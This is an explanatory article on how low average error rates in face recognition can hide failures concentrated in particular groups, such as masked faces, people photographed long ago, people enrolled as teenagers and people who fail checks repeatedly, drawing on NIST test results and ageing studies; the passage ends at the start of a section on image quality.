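# How low average error rates conceal failures concentrated in particular groups and conditions

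## What an average error rate measures and what it leaves out

The average error rate of an automated system is the number of errors it makes in a test divided by the number of cases. Developers and buyers use it to compare systems, track progress from year to year and judge whether a system is good enough to use. Because it is a ratio of two totals, it doesn't show which cases went wrong. A face recognition system with an average error rate of 0.1% may fail about one time in a thousand for everybody, or it may work almost perfectly for most people and fail one time in five for a small group.

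A slice is any subset of test cases that can be picked out by a shared property, such as photos from one model of camera or searches for people over 70. A system may do well or badly on a slice. A failure pocket is a describable group of people, inputs or conditions in which a system fails far more often than it does on average.

Errors are scattered when every describable kind of case has about the same chance of going wrong, and structured when some shared property raises that chance. If 1,000 errors fall at random among a million cases, a group of 5,000 cases will contain about five, give or take a few. If it contains 500, chance is not a plausible explanation. The distinction matters in use as well as in testing, because a second attempt will often correct a scattered error but may not correct a structured one.

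### How face recognition works and how testers score it

Face recognition is a good case for studying this problem because the tests are very large and the best average error rates are very low. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs open tests of finished software submitted by developers, using photos that the developers do not have. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) covers 203 algorithms. The main collection held 26.6 million US law enforcement portrait photos of 12.3 million people. With good photos, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first in slightly more than 0.1% of searches of a 12-million-person database. Error rates had fallen about a hundredfold since 2010, and the remaining errors came largely from ageing, facial injury and poor images.

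The software converts each photo into a template, a compact numerical description of the face. It compares two templates and produces a similarity score, which measures how alike the faces are. A one-to-one comparison checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a traveller's face must match a passport. A one-to-many search compares one photo with a whole database of enrolled people, which testers call the gallery.

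To turn scores into decisions, the operator sets a threshold, the similarity score above which the system declares that two photos show the same person. Developers choose their own scales, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides that accompanies the agency's public results, warns against treating a score as the probability of a match. It also defines the main error rates:

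| Term | Cases that count | What counts as an error | NIST's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Searches for an enrolled person | The search does not return that person | False negative identification rate (FNIR) |
| False alarm rate | Searches for a person who is not enrolled | The search still returns someone | False positive identification rate (FPIR) |
| False match rate | One-to-one comparisons of two different people | The system declares a match | False match rate (FMR) |

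When a one-to-one comparison fails to match two images of the same person, the error is called a false non-match. Each error rate has its own denominator, so an average error rate in face recognition is normally an average of one kind of error.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. In tests by Grother and colleagues, one Microsoft algorithm missed 0.3% of mugshots when a search only had to rank the right person first, whatever the score. It missed 1.2% with a threshold that limited false alarms to one search in 100. The right threshold depends on the job. A police investigator with one photo from a robbery can set the threshold at zero and look through a long list of candidates. A passport office with 10,000 applications a day and staff to review ten cases an hour might aim for a false alarm rate of 2.4%, which gives the reviewers 240 cases a day.

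Large galleries make the task harder, because every enrolled stranger is another chance of a false match. If a search amounts to N independent comparisons, the false alarm rate is roughly N times the false match rate, as long as the result is small. A false match rate of one in a million then gives a false alarm rate of about 1% in a gallery of 10,000 people. This multiplication does not hold for some products, which search in other ways.

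A system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it usually cannot adjust the threshold for the person in the photo. The same threshold can produce more misses in one group and more false alarms in another, which NIST considers central to the debate about bias.

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose a system carries out 1,000,000 searches for enrolled people and misses 1,000 of them. Its average miss rate is 0.1%. Suppose also that 5,000 of the searches belong to a failure pocket, such as photos from one badly placed camera, and that 500 of the misses occur there. The miss rate in the pocket is 10%. The other 500 misses occur among the remaining 995,000 searches, where the miss rate is about 0.05%. A person in the pocket is about 200 times as likely to be missed as a person outside it.

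The two rates combine into the average in proportion to the number of cases behind them. If a test divides into groups that do not overlap, with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and error rates e₁, e₂ and so on, then the average error rate E is:

E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

In the example, the pocket contributes 0.005 × 10% = 0.05 percentage points to the average and everything else contributes 0.995 × 0.05%, which is also about 0.05 points, so about half of the average comes from one in every 200 searches. A developer who looked only at the average would have no reason to fix the 500 misses in the pocket before the 500 outside it, even though fixing those in the pocket might only require moving one camera.

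The formula also limits how bad a single group can be. Every term in the sum is zero or more, so no single term can exceed the total. For any group with share p and error rate e, this means p × e ≤ E, and therefore:

e ≤ E / p

The group reaches this limit when it contains every error in the test. No error rate can exceed 100%, so for very small groups the limit stops having any force. For an average error rate of 0.1%, the limits are as follows:

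| Group's share of cases | Highest error rate the average permits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

A low average limits how high the error rate can be in a large group, as the top rows show. If the average is 0.1%, half of the users cannot have a 5% error rate. The limit is looser for smaller groups. In a database of 12 million people, 0.1% is 12,000 people, and the system could fail every one of them without raising the average above 0.1%, provided each person is searched equally often.

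The same limit follows from a more general result. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, whether or not anyone has a name for it, and ask how high the average loss in the worst one can be. Write μ for the expected error of a case given its recorded attributes. The worst-case value is then the minimum, over all numbers η, of

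(1/α) × average of max(μ − η, 0) + η

The minimum over η can be no larger than the value at η = 0, which is (1/α) × average of μ, or the average error rate divided by the share. The exact worst case is often lower, because it equals the mean of μ over the worst α of the cases. Li and colleagues also look for the smallest share at which the worst case is still acceptable. If an operator in the camera example tolerates a 1% miss rate, the simple limit shows that every group containing at least 10% of searches is acceptable. Someone who knew about the pocket, and knew that the other misses were scattered, could show the same for every group above about 5.2%, since a group of that size must include many ordinary searches along with the bad ones.

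An error rate for a slice is itself an average, so it can hide a pocket of failures in the same way. Suppose the tester in the example reports results by site, and the site with the bad camera accounts for 50,000 searches. The site's miss rate is about 1%, which is ten times the overall rate and worth investigating, but only a tenth of the rate at the camera. In a medical example from Li and colleagues, a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin had an error that varied much more between groups defined by age and race together than between groups defined by either alone.

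Some researchers report other summaries alongside the average. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group does worst, and group-balanced accuracy, which gives every group the same weight regardless of size. In the camera example, the error rate is 0.1% on the ordinary average, about 5% on the group-balanced average and 10% in the worst group. All three figures are correct, but the two larger ones can be calculated only if someone has already defined the group where the failures are concentrated. The ordinary average doesn't require this, which is one reason it is so widely used.

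### When the mix of cases changes

The shares in the formula come from the test and may be different in use. If the pocket in the example grows from 0.5% to 1% of searches and nothing else changes, the average becomes 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.05%, or about 0.15%. The operator sees 50% more misses, although the software has not changed. The same software would average about 0.55% if the pocket made up 5% of searches, and 0.05% if the bad camera were removed.

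The COVID-19 pandemic caused a change of this kind on a large scale. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 one-to-one algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic, using border-crossing photos with digitally added face masks. At a threshold that let through no more than one impostor in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of people with masks that covered most of the face. Several algorithms that failed on fewer than 1% of unmasked faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones.

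Before 2020, so few travellers wore masks that errors on masked faces had almost no effect on any average, so this weakness did not hurt the algorithms' rankings. At a checkpoint where half the travellers wore such masks, the formula gives even the best algorithms an average error rate of about 2.7%, nine times the unmasked figure. These numbers are approximate because the study used masks drawn by software, which fitted each face more neatly than real ones would. Developers were able to reduce the weakness once they had a reason to work on it. NIST later found that error rates on masked faces had fallen by as much as a factor of ten in some newer algorithms.

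Even without a disruption like a pandemic, the mix of people and photos in a test can differ from the mix in use. Grother and colleagues selected people for their mugshot trials "without heed to demographics", so the proportions were whatever the police collection happened to have. That is reasonable for comparing products, but another operator's population will have other proportions. False alarms also depend on who is in the gallery, and NIST cautions that its false alarm figures for demographic groups do not carry over to other galleries. Image quality matters too, and an error rate from passport photos has little bearing on a search with a poor image. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* contrasts controlled settings such as passport checks, where modern systems can be highly accurate with cooperative people, with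 the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom police arrested after an identification from a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face.

### Repeated failure of the same person

A miss rate is the share of searches that fail, so it doesn't show how the failures are distributed among people. Suppose the 5,000 searches in the pocket come from 500 people who each use the system ten times. The 500 misses could be spread evenly, so that each person has the nuisance of failing once and trying again. Or 50 people could fail all ten times, which locks them out of the system, while the other 450 never fail. The pocket's miss rate is 10% in both cases.

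When the average error rate is 10%, one person in 1,000 will fail three times in a row if each attempt fails independently, but 100 in 1,000 will if the same people fail every time. In discussing masks, Ngan and colleagues note that a second attempt helps when a user can correct a pose or an expression, but may not help when the failure is a systematic property of the algorithm.

Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, found that systems that verify people by voice fail to recognise some speakers more often than others. They called the speakers whom the systems handle normally "sheep" and those whom the systems are especially likely to miss "goats". For the 39 women with at least five test recordings each, two statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that all the speakers were equally easy to recognise, at the 1% significance level. At one threshold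 setting, the most goat-like quarter of the speakers accounted for 75% of the misses.

The 75% figure is the weakest part of the evidence. The data included only 535 trials in which the speaker was the person claimed, and the system missed 1% of them at that setting, so the figure appears to rest on about five misses. The significance tests used every score, so they are much more reliable. Doddington and colleagues thought a continuum was more likely than a separate class of goats, and they acknowledged that something other than the voice, such as the type of telephone, might explain part of the effect.

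*The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) reports that, in tests on iris images, the category a person fell into depended on the recognition system's settings as well as on the person, and that the boundaries between categories were unstable. This is a good argument against permanently labelling anyone a "goat", the term for a person whom a system often fails to recognise. But someone who has to use one system with one setting every working day may still be rejected often.

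Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier for Uber Eats in England, was in that position. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that the company increased its selfie checks after Manjang joined in 2019, and told him in 2021 that it would remove his account because of "continued mismatches". According to the Guernsey Press (2024), Manjang said the app regularly asked for new selfies although his appearance had not changed. Uber said its checks include robust human review. The parties settled out of court, so no judge ruled on why the checks had failed, and Manjang went back to work. A miss rate would count his whole experience as a handful of errors among a very large number of selfies.

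People with facial differences report similar trouble. In a survey by Face Equality International, which campaigns on their behalf, 8% of those who had tried to unlock a phone with their face said it never worked. Schneier, in *Failures in Face Recognition*, quotes a WIRED report on people who could not reach public services because face checks failed, and argues for backup systems that are easy to use. These personal accounts are not a reliable measure of how common the problem is. Many standard tests do not fill this gap because they cannot detect repeated failure. In their main mugshot trials, Grother and colleagues ran 154,549 searches for enrolled people, each for a different person. This design keeps the statistics simple, but it cannot show whether the same person would fail repeatedly.

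The same person can also fail on several systems. Suppose three banks each use a face check that fails 1% of customers. If the failures are independent, one customer in a million fails at all three banks, but if the checks all fail the same people, one in 100 does. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) defines systemic failure as a person failing on every system they encounter, and measures it by dividing the observed rate by the rate expected if failures were independent. When the three checks fail the same people, this ratio is 10,000, yet each bank can correctly report 99% accuracy. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found systemic failure to be pervasive in the commercial systems it examined.

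### How much each error costs

An average error rate gives every error the same weight, but NIST lists cases in which the same type of error has very different results. If a door system fails to recognize a worker, the worker has to try again or find another way in. If a visa office fails to recognize a refused applicant who has reapplied under a new name, the applicant gains and the country may lose. A casino that wrongly matches a visitor to its list of big spenders might offer free hospitality, whereas the same mistake in live surveillance could get someone thrown out of a sports arena or detained.

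The earlier formula can include harm as one more factor. If each error in group g does harm c, the group contributes p × e × c to the expected harm per case. If the camera in the earlier example stands at an emergency exit where a miss does 20 times as much harm as a miss elsewhere, its 500 misses account for about 95% of all the harm, though they are half of the errors. Concentrated errors may not be worth fixing if they do almost no harm.

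### Equal averages with opposite weak groups

Different combinations of group error rates can produce the same average, so two systems with the same average error rate can fail different people. For example, the million searches discussed earlier might include two groups of 5,000, P and Q.

| Group | Searches | Misses by system A | Misses by system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 3 (0.06%) |
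| Q | 5,000 | 3 (0.06%) | 500 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 497 (0.05%) | 497 (0.05%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |

A buyer who sees only the bottom row has no basis for choosing. But for people in group P, the choice determines whether their failure rate is one in ten or about one in 1,700.

Real algorithms differ in this way, though less neatly. In tests by Grother and colleagues, one algorithm from NEC and one from Microsoft each failed to rank the right person first in 0.3% of mugshot searches. On "wild" photos, which came from photojournalists and amateur photographers, the NEC algorithm missed 8.8% and the Microsoft algorithm 3.3%. With a threshold that limited false alarms to one search in 100, NEC's algorithm did better on webcam photos, missing 1.3% against 4.1% for Microsoft's, but worse on wild photos, missing 38.0% against 34.4%. If 56% of the searches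 used webcam photos and 44% used wild ones, both algorithms would miss about 17.4% on average. This mixture is hypothetical, because NIST searched the wild photos against a separate gallery, but the average for a real mixture would be calculated the same way.

Models that perform equally well overall can still give conflicting predictions for the same input, which is known in machine learning as model multiplicity (*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2025). *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) measures how this affects different groups of patients when hospitals use models to predict deaths. It takes all the candidate models whose overall performance is within a small margin of the best, and for each group finds the largest gap in performance between any two of them. Performance here means how reliably a model ranks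 patients who die above patients who survive. A large gap means that choosing between models with similar overall performance can greatly change how well the predictions work for that group.

The limit derived earlier also caps how much the error rates of two systems with the same average can differ within a group. If both average 0.1%, they can differ by at most 20 percentage points in a group that makes up 0.5% of cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) applies this reasoning to individual patients by measuring how often two equally good medical models, picked at random, give the same person the same diagnosis. When the models often disagree about a patient, the diagnosis depends on which one the hospital happened to install.

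### When the average is the right figure

The average error rate is enough to guide a buyer who wants the lowest total cost of errors if the mix of cases in the test matches the mix in use and will stay the same, and if every error costs the same amount. The total cost is then the number of cases times the cost per error times the average error rate. Group rates affect that total only through the average, so the buyer should choose the system with the lowest average, whatever the breakdown by group.

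Grother and colleagues argue that the consequences of errors grow in proportion to the error rate, so doubling the miss rate at a door also doubles the delay and inconvenience. For the same reason, they report misses instead of hits, since a fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% looks trivial but doubles the number of failures. They advise buyers to prefer the most accurate algorithm when no other performance or economic considerations apply. The average error rate also has a statistical advantage, because it uses every case in the test, whereas a small group's error rate may rest on a few dozen cases.

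The argument is sound for an operator who bears the consequences of errors and does not care whom they affect. Someone who does care, because the law requires equal treatment or because 50 people cannot get into their own accounts, no longer treats all errors as equally serious and needs the error rates for each group. The argument also assumes that the mix stays the same, which is harder to check in advance. Grother and colleagues warn that their rankings vary with the kind of image and the mode of operation. In early 2020, a buyer could have used the averages to pick an algorithm with an error rate below 1% on unmasked faces. By the summer, it might have been turning away half of the people who came to the gate in a mask.

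## Ageing, injury and the last misses in face search

The lowest miss rate in NIST's 2019 test of face search was 0.038%, or 58 misses in 154,549 searches. Microsoft's microsoft-5 algorithm achieved this under fairly easy conditions. The gallery held 640,000 people with all of their earlier photos, and a search counted as a success if the right person appeared anywhere in a list of 50 candidates. With 12 million people in the gallery, the same algorithm missed 0.06%. The software dates from 2018, and newer algorithms are more accurate, but the test is still useful because Grother and colleagues examined the photos behind the misses and published their findings.

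### What caused the misses

The misses had six causes. NIST considered only three of them a fair test of software for recognising people from police portraits.

| Cause | Fair test? |
|---|---|
| Ageing: many years between the two photos | Yes |
| Injury, such as a bruised or bandaged face | Yes |
| A second face in the picture, such as one printed on a T-shirt | Yes |
| An object that is not a face | No |
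| A profile view | No |
| A wrong identity label | No |

People in police custody age, get hurt and wear printed T-shirts, so face search software used there has to cope with all three. The other causes of misses are faults in the test. For example, a wrong identity label puts photos of two different people under one identity. The test then counts a miss when an algorithm correctly gives the pair a low score.

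Grother and colleagues recalculated the miss rates without the known images of the last three kinds. With 12 million people in the gallery, the results were:

| Enrolled photos | What counts as a success | Algorithm | Original miss rate | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent only | Right person first | nec-2 | 0.31% | 0.13% |
| Most recent only | Right person first | microsoft-5 | 0.52% | 0.37% |
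| Most recent only | Right person in top 50 | nec-2 | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| Most recent only | Right person in top 50 | microsoft-5 | 0.21% | 0.09% |
| All earlier photos | Right person first | nec-2 | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| All earlier photos | Right person first | microsoft-5 | 0.25% | 0.24% |

With one enrolled photo per person, the correction removed more than half of the apparent misses by nec-2, an algorithm from NEC. It also moved nec-2 slightly ahead of microsoft-5, which had led on the original figures for a list of 50 candidates. The correction mattered much less when the gallery held all of a person's earlier photos, probably because one bad photo does little harm when there are also good ones. In March 2020 NIST removed the faulty images from its frontal mugshot tests, and every algorithm's miss rate fell, as Grother and colleagues record in a later supplement.

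When an average error rate is this close to zero, mistakes in the test data can outnumber mistakes by the software. The NIST team also reviewed 600 pairs of photos that at least one of two leading algorithms had failed to match within the top 50. About 35% of the pairs included a profile view or, more rarely, a photo turned on its side. Another 30% included a tattoo of a face, and 15% showed two different people. The remaining 20% included very poor images, such as blurred or partly cropped scans, and a few showed faces with injuries, bandages or heavy cosmetics. No software could match the tattoos or the mislabelled pairs, so these alone kept the miss rate in that version of the test from falling below about 0.18%, a level one algorithm, microsoft-4, had already reached.

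Ageing is also listed for the 600 pairs, but without a percentage, and the other four categories already add up to 100%. NIST's conclusion that ageing, injury and poor images account for most of the remaining errors roughly fits the figures, since 20% of 600 is 120 searches, or 0.08% of the total, which is close to the corrected miss rates for a list of 50. How much each of the three causes contributes is much less certain. In conference remarks reported in AFCEA's *NIST*, Grother attributed the remaining errors mostly to long-term ageing and to injury, for example from a fight, but the review of the 600 pairs mentions injury only "in a few cases".

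### How ageing turns into misses

Ageing is the easiest of these causes to study because both photos have dates. NIST enrolled the earliest photo of each of 3.1 million adults, then searched the gallery with 10.3 million photos taken up to 18 years later. The table gives miss rates by time lapse for five of the algorithms. In the "first place" columns, a search succeeds if the right person ranks first, whatever the score. In the "strict threshold" columns, the score must also exceed a threshold that limits false alarms to one search in 1,000.

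| Algorithm | First place, 0–2 years | First place, 8–10 years | First place, 14–18 years | Strict threshold, 0–2 years | Strict threshold, 8–10 years | Strict threshold, 14–18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nec-2 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| microsoft-4 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 25.9% |
| yitu-4 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 20.1% |
| idemia-4 | 1.1% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
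| cogent-3 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 23.8% | 42.1% |

Ageing causes far more misses under the strict threshold than when the right person only has to rank first. To rank first, that person only has to score higher than the most similar stranger in the gallery. The threshold has to exceed the highest-scoring stranger's score in 999 of every 1,000 searches for people who are not enrolled, so in an ordinary search it is well above any stranger's score.

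Suppose a face search system gives two photos of the same person a similarity score of 90 if they were taken on the same day, and three points less for every year between them. The threshold for reporting a match is 60, and the highest-scoring stranger in a typical search gets 40. After ten years the person's score drops below the threshold and the system stops reporting a match, but the person still ranks first among the candidates for almost seven more years.

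The figures for microsoft-4 fit this explanation. At 14 to 18 years, it missed 25.9% of searches under the strict threshold but failed to rank the right person first in only 1.6%. So in at least 94% of the threshold misses, it ranked the right person first but scored them below the threshold.

With recent photos, nec-2 and microsoft-4 each failed to rank the correct person first in 0.3% of searches, so a buyer who looked only at that result would have seen no difference between them. With old photos and a strict threshold, microsoft-4 missed almost ten times as many people as nec-2. Across all the algorithms, Grother and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made fewer errors with photos 18 years old than middling ones made with photos four years old.

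Ageing also matters more than the size of the gallery. When the gallery grew from 640,000 people to 12 million, the share of searches in which nec-2 failed to rank the right person first rose only from 0.26% to 0.31%. The later supplement by Grother and colleagues compares the two effects at a threshold that allows one false alarm in 100 searches. For every algorithm shown, 18 years of ageing raised the miss rate considerably more than enlarging the gallery to 12 million did.

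By early 2023 NIST was ranking algorithms separately on old photos. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, Idemia had the best result in the main mugshot category, with 99.88% correct in a gallery of 12 million. NEC led on mugshots at least 12 years apart, and CloudWalk led on border photos at least ten years apart.

### Correct matches with weak scores

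Grother and colleagues estimate that for at least 5% of images, a search will often rank the right person first but with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones. Ageing between photos is one cause of these weak matches, and poor photo quality is another. When a match is this weak, someone has to compare the two faces and decide whether they are the same person.

When a detective reviews a candidate list with no score threshold, a correct match ranked first is as useful with a low similarity score as with a high one. If the operator sets a threshold, every correct match that scores below it becomes a miss.

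The most common summary of a face search algorithm is the share of searches in which the right person ranks first. This figure counts weak and strong matches equally, so a buyer can't tell from it how the software will perform when matches must score above a threshold. In a gallery of 12 million people with all their earlier photos, the best algorithm in the 2019 comparison missed 7.9% of enrolled people when the threshold limited false alarms to one search in 1,000. By early 2021, with one recent photo per person, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5%, and all the others missed more than 8%.

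As the threshold rose, NEC's miss rate stayed fairly flat until the threshold allowed only about one false alarm in 400 searches, and then it climbed quickly. At that point, the low scores from old or poor photos of the same person overlap with the high scores from photos of different people who look alike, including twins.

### Following the same people for years

Each group of photos in NIST's ageing table contains different people, so error rates can differ between groups for reasons other than ageing. The share of searches in which nec-2 failed to rank the right person first fell from 0.6% at 12 to 14 years to 0.4% at 14 to 18 years. This is probably because the people whom the police photographed again after so long differ from the others, not because faces become easier to recognise after 14 years. Grother and colleagues say they did not measure a rate of ageing, and they point to studies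 that follow individuals.

Fitting a straight trend line to all the scores does not solve this problem. Suppose Ana's photos score 70 after one year and 66 after three, and Ben's photos score 80 after nine years and 76 after 11. Both sets of scores fall by two points a year. But a line through all four scores rises by about one point a year, because the later scores all come from Ben, whose scores are higher to begin with.

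A mixed-effects model avoids this mistake by giving each person a separate line. In 2017, Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, in *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, used such a model on police photos of people with repeated arrests. For person i, the score after a given number of years is:

score = (γ₀ + b₀ᵢ) + (γ₁ + b₁ᵢ) × years + ε

The "fixed effects" are γ₀, the average starting score, and γ₁, the average change per year. The "random effects", b₀ᵢ and b₁ᵢ, are how much person i's starting score and yearly change differ from those averages. The last term, ε, covers whatever makes one photo score higher or lower than the person's own line, such as a poor camera.

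The larger of the two collections came from the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida and contained 147,784 photos of 18,007 people. The other, from the Michigan State Police, had 82,450 photos of 9,572 people. Everyone was at least 18 in their first photo and had several more taken over at least five years. Deb and colleagues compared each person's earliest photo with all the later ones, using two commercial products they call COTS-A and COTS-B. They did not run COTS-B on the Pinellas photos because its developer had trained it on them.

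On the Pinellas photos, the average score from COTS-A fell by 0.143 standard deviations a year, or one standard deviation in seven years. On the Michigan photos, the same fall took a little over nine years with either product.

The model also estimates how much the yearly change varies between people. For COTS-A on the Pinellas photos, the standard deviation was 0.06. If the differences follow a bell curve, about one person in 40 loses more than 0.26 standard deviations a year, which adds up to a full standard deviation in less than four years. Another one in 40 loses less than 0.03 a year. A single rate of ageing would hide the people whose photos go out of date fastest.

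Deb and colleagues then estimated how long it takes for the lines of 1% of people to drop below the threshold that gives a false match rate of one in 10,000, first using time lapse alone and then adjusting for photo quality. The table also includes their summary of results from an earlier study by Best-Rowden and Jain.

| Study | Software | Photos | Years, time lapse only | Years, assuming photos of average quality |
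|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-Rowden and Jain | Earlier version of COTS-A | Pinellas | 6.5 | – |
| Best-Rowden and Jain | Another product | A different police collection | 5.5 | – |
| Deb and colleagues | COTS-A | Pinellas | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Deb and colleagues | COTS-A | Michigan | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Deb and colleagues | COTS-B | Michigan | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The new version of COTS-A lasted four years longer than the old one on the same collection, even though its scores fell slightly faster, by 0.143 standard deviations a year against 0.136. It lasted longer because it separated scores for the same person more widely from scores for different people, so a face could change more before its score fell to the threshold.

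The COTS-B result shows how easily the effect of poor photos can be mistaken for that of ageing. COTS-B appeared to last only 5.5 years when Deb and colleagues considered time lapse alone, but 8.5 years once they allowed for photo quality. It was more sensitive to photo quality than COTS-A. COTS-A gave women lower scores than men, while COTS-B scored men and women almost identically but gave white people lower scores than black people, and that gap widened with time.

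These lifetimes do not carry over to searches of large databases. A false match rate of one in 10,000 is reasonable for checking one person against one photo, but in a gallery of 12 million people it would wrongly match about 1,200 people in every search. The operator would need a much higher threshold, and the scores of ageing faces would fall below it sooner. The estimates also describe each person's trend line, and a single bad photo can score below the threshold years before the line crosses it.

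### People enrolled as teenagers

Both the 2019 NIST experiment and the study by Deb and colleagues included only adults. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk on whether face recognition is a solved problem, Grother listed four kinds of remaining error: the three from 2019 (very poor image quality, long-term ageing and injury) and children.

One test presented in the talk used photos taken at border entry. The gallery held 1.6 million people, balanced by sex and age group, and NIST ran 3.8 million searches balanced by sex, age group and time lapse. For people enrolled as young teenagers, Clearview AI's February 2024 algorithm had a miss rate after ten years of 15.5% for females and 22.3% for males. Recognition was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Men were generally easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years, when females were easier to recognise.

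These percentages apply to Clearview's algorithm, and Grother notes that some others are much better. But an algorithm that Panasonic submitted in 2023 also had higher miss rates for people enrolled as teenagers, which Grother attributes to rapid ageing. Its miss rates rose only slowly between 10 and 15 years after enrolment, which suggests that much of the increase happens in the first decade, while the face is still growing.

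These failures are concentrated among people who were young when they were enrolled and are searched for many years later. A teenager whose photo is a few months old may be easy to recognise, and so may a 50-year-old whose photo was taken at 40. A tester who reports miss rates by time lapse alone will average people enrolled as teenagers together with people enrolled at 40. The overall average may hide the problem even more. If searches for people enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier made up 0.5% of the total, and 19% of those searches failed, they would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the average miss rate.

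Balancing the time lapse matters for the same reason. In an earlier NIST study of visa photos (Grother, 2014), the average time lapse was 1.6 years for children up to age three and 3.0 years for those aged four to eight. A simple comparison of those two groups therefore mixes the effect of being young with the effect of having an older photo. The 2026 test gave every age group the same spread of time lapses, so readers can see the two effects separately.

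### Replacing old photos

In his 2026 talk, Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the search photo is good enough and has not been manipulated, and the enrolled photo is no more than "X years old". He does not give a value for X, and no single value would be right for every age group, algorithm and threshold.

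The standard remedy is to take a new photo on a schedule, as passport offices do at renewal. Grother and colleagues describe this as the only way to mitigate ageing. The figures below are estimates of the benefit, calculated from their table for the strict threshold and on the assumption that searches are spread evenly over the life of the photo.

| How often the operator replaces the photo | Average miss rate, microsoft-4 | Average miss rate, nec-2 |
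|---|---|---|
| Every 4 years | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Every 10 years | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Not at all in 18 years | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Replacing photos every four years instead of every ten would halve microsoft-4's misses. But nec-2 would miss fewer people with photos up to 18 years old than microsoft-4 would with photos no more than four years old. An operator with outdated software may therefore gain more from upgrading it than from replacing the photos. In a small example from Grother's 2026 talk, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them with high confidence.

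Renewal schedules also fail to keep some photos current. Grother and colleagues point out that some people let a passport expire and skip a cycle, and that others may submit a photo from the same session for two applications five years apart, so the photo in the second passport is at least five years old when it is issued. Police collections have no renewal schedule, because a person gets a new mugshot only after another arrest. In one NIST gallery of 1.6 million people, 80% had a single enrolled photo.

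An access system could avoid appointments to retake photos by saving a new photo each time it recognises someone. Grother and colleagues warn that this is hazardous if the match could be false. If an impostor got through once, their photo would replace the real user's, and the system might then reject the real user.

Another option is to keep every photo instead of replacing the old ones. In 2019 this appeared to cut miss rates by as much as half. But after NIST removed the faulty images from the test, galleries with only the most recent photo gave better results than galleries with the whole history. Much of that benefit had come from having another usable photo when one was a tattoo or a profile view. Extra photos are still useful for this in a real database, where nobody has removed the faulty images.

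### Why there is no miss rate for injury

A new photo can help when an accident has permanently changed someone's face, but nobody can schedule it in advance. After a temporary injury, a new photo may make a match less likely. If the police photograph someone with a swollen face and keep only that picture, a search after the swelling has gone will compare a healed face with an injured one.

The larger difference between ageing and injury is how much testers know about them. Every photo in the NIST collection has a date, so a computer can calculate the time lapse for millions of pairs, including all those the software matched correctly. The photos have no similar record of injury. Grother and colleagues found injured faces by looking at misses, and they do not give a miss rate for them. Grother's 2026 list still includes injury, again without a figure.

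Calculating a miss rate for injured people requires both the number of misses that involved an injured face and the total number of searches that did, and the total is unknown. Suppose that six of the 58 misses in the best 2019 result involved an injury. If 60 of the 154,549 searches had shown an injured face, the miss rate for injured people would be 10%. If 6,000 had, it would be 0.1%, which is less than three times the average.

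Grother and colleagues note that drug use can speed up ageing and that elective surgery may delay its effects, but that nobody had formally quantified the effect of surgery on face recognition. Drug use or surgery could explain some of the differences between individuals that Deb and colleagues measured. Without a record of who had used drugs or had surgery, a model can estimate how much people vary but cannot identify the cause.

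To measure the effect of injury, a police force could ask officers to note visible injuries when they take a photo. A tester could also have people examine a random sample of all search photos, including those from successful searches. If one photo in 200 shows an injury, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 100 injured faces. If the miss rate for injured faces were 10%, about ten of those searches would fail, which is enough to reveal a serious problem. If it were 0.1%, probably none would fail, and the tester would need a far larger sample to compare the miss rate for injured faces with the rate for everyone else.

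## Pose, image quality and the conditions of capture

Unlike ageing or injury, a turned head, a dim room or a cheap camera leaves the face itself unchanged, but it can still cause a miss because the software works only from the photo. These failures cluster at particular cameras and sites, so whoever installs the camera can affect the miss rate as much as whoever writes the algorithm.

### How a bad photo leads to an error

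A poor-quality photo can cause errors when the software finds and aligns the face, when it makes the template, and when it compares that template with others.

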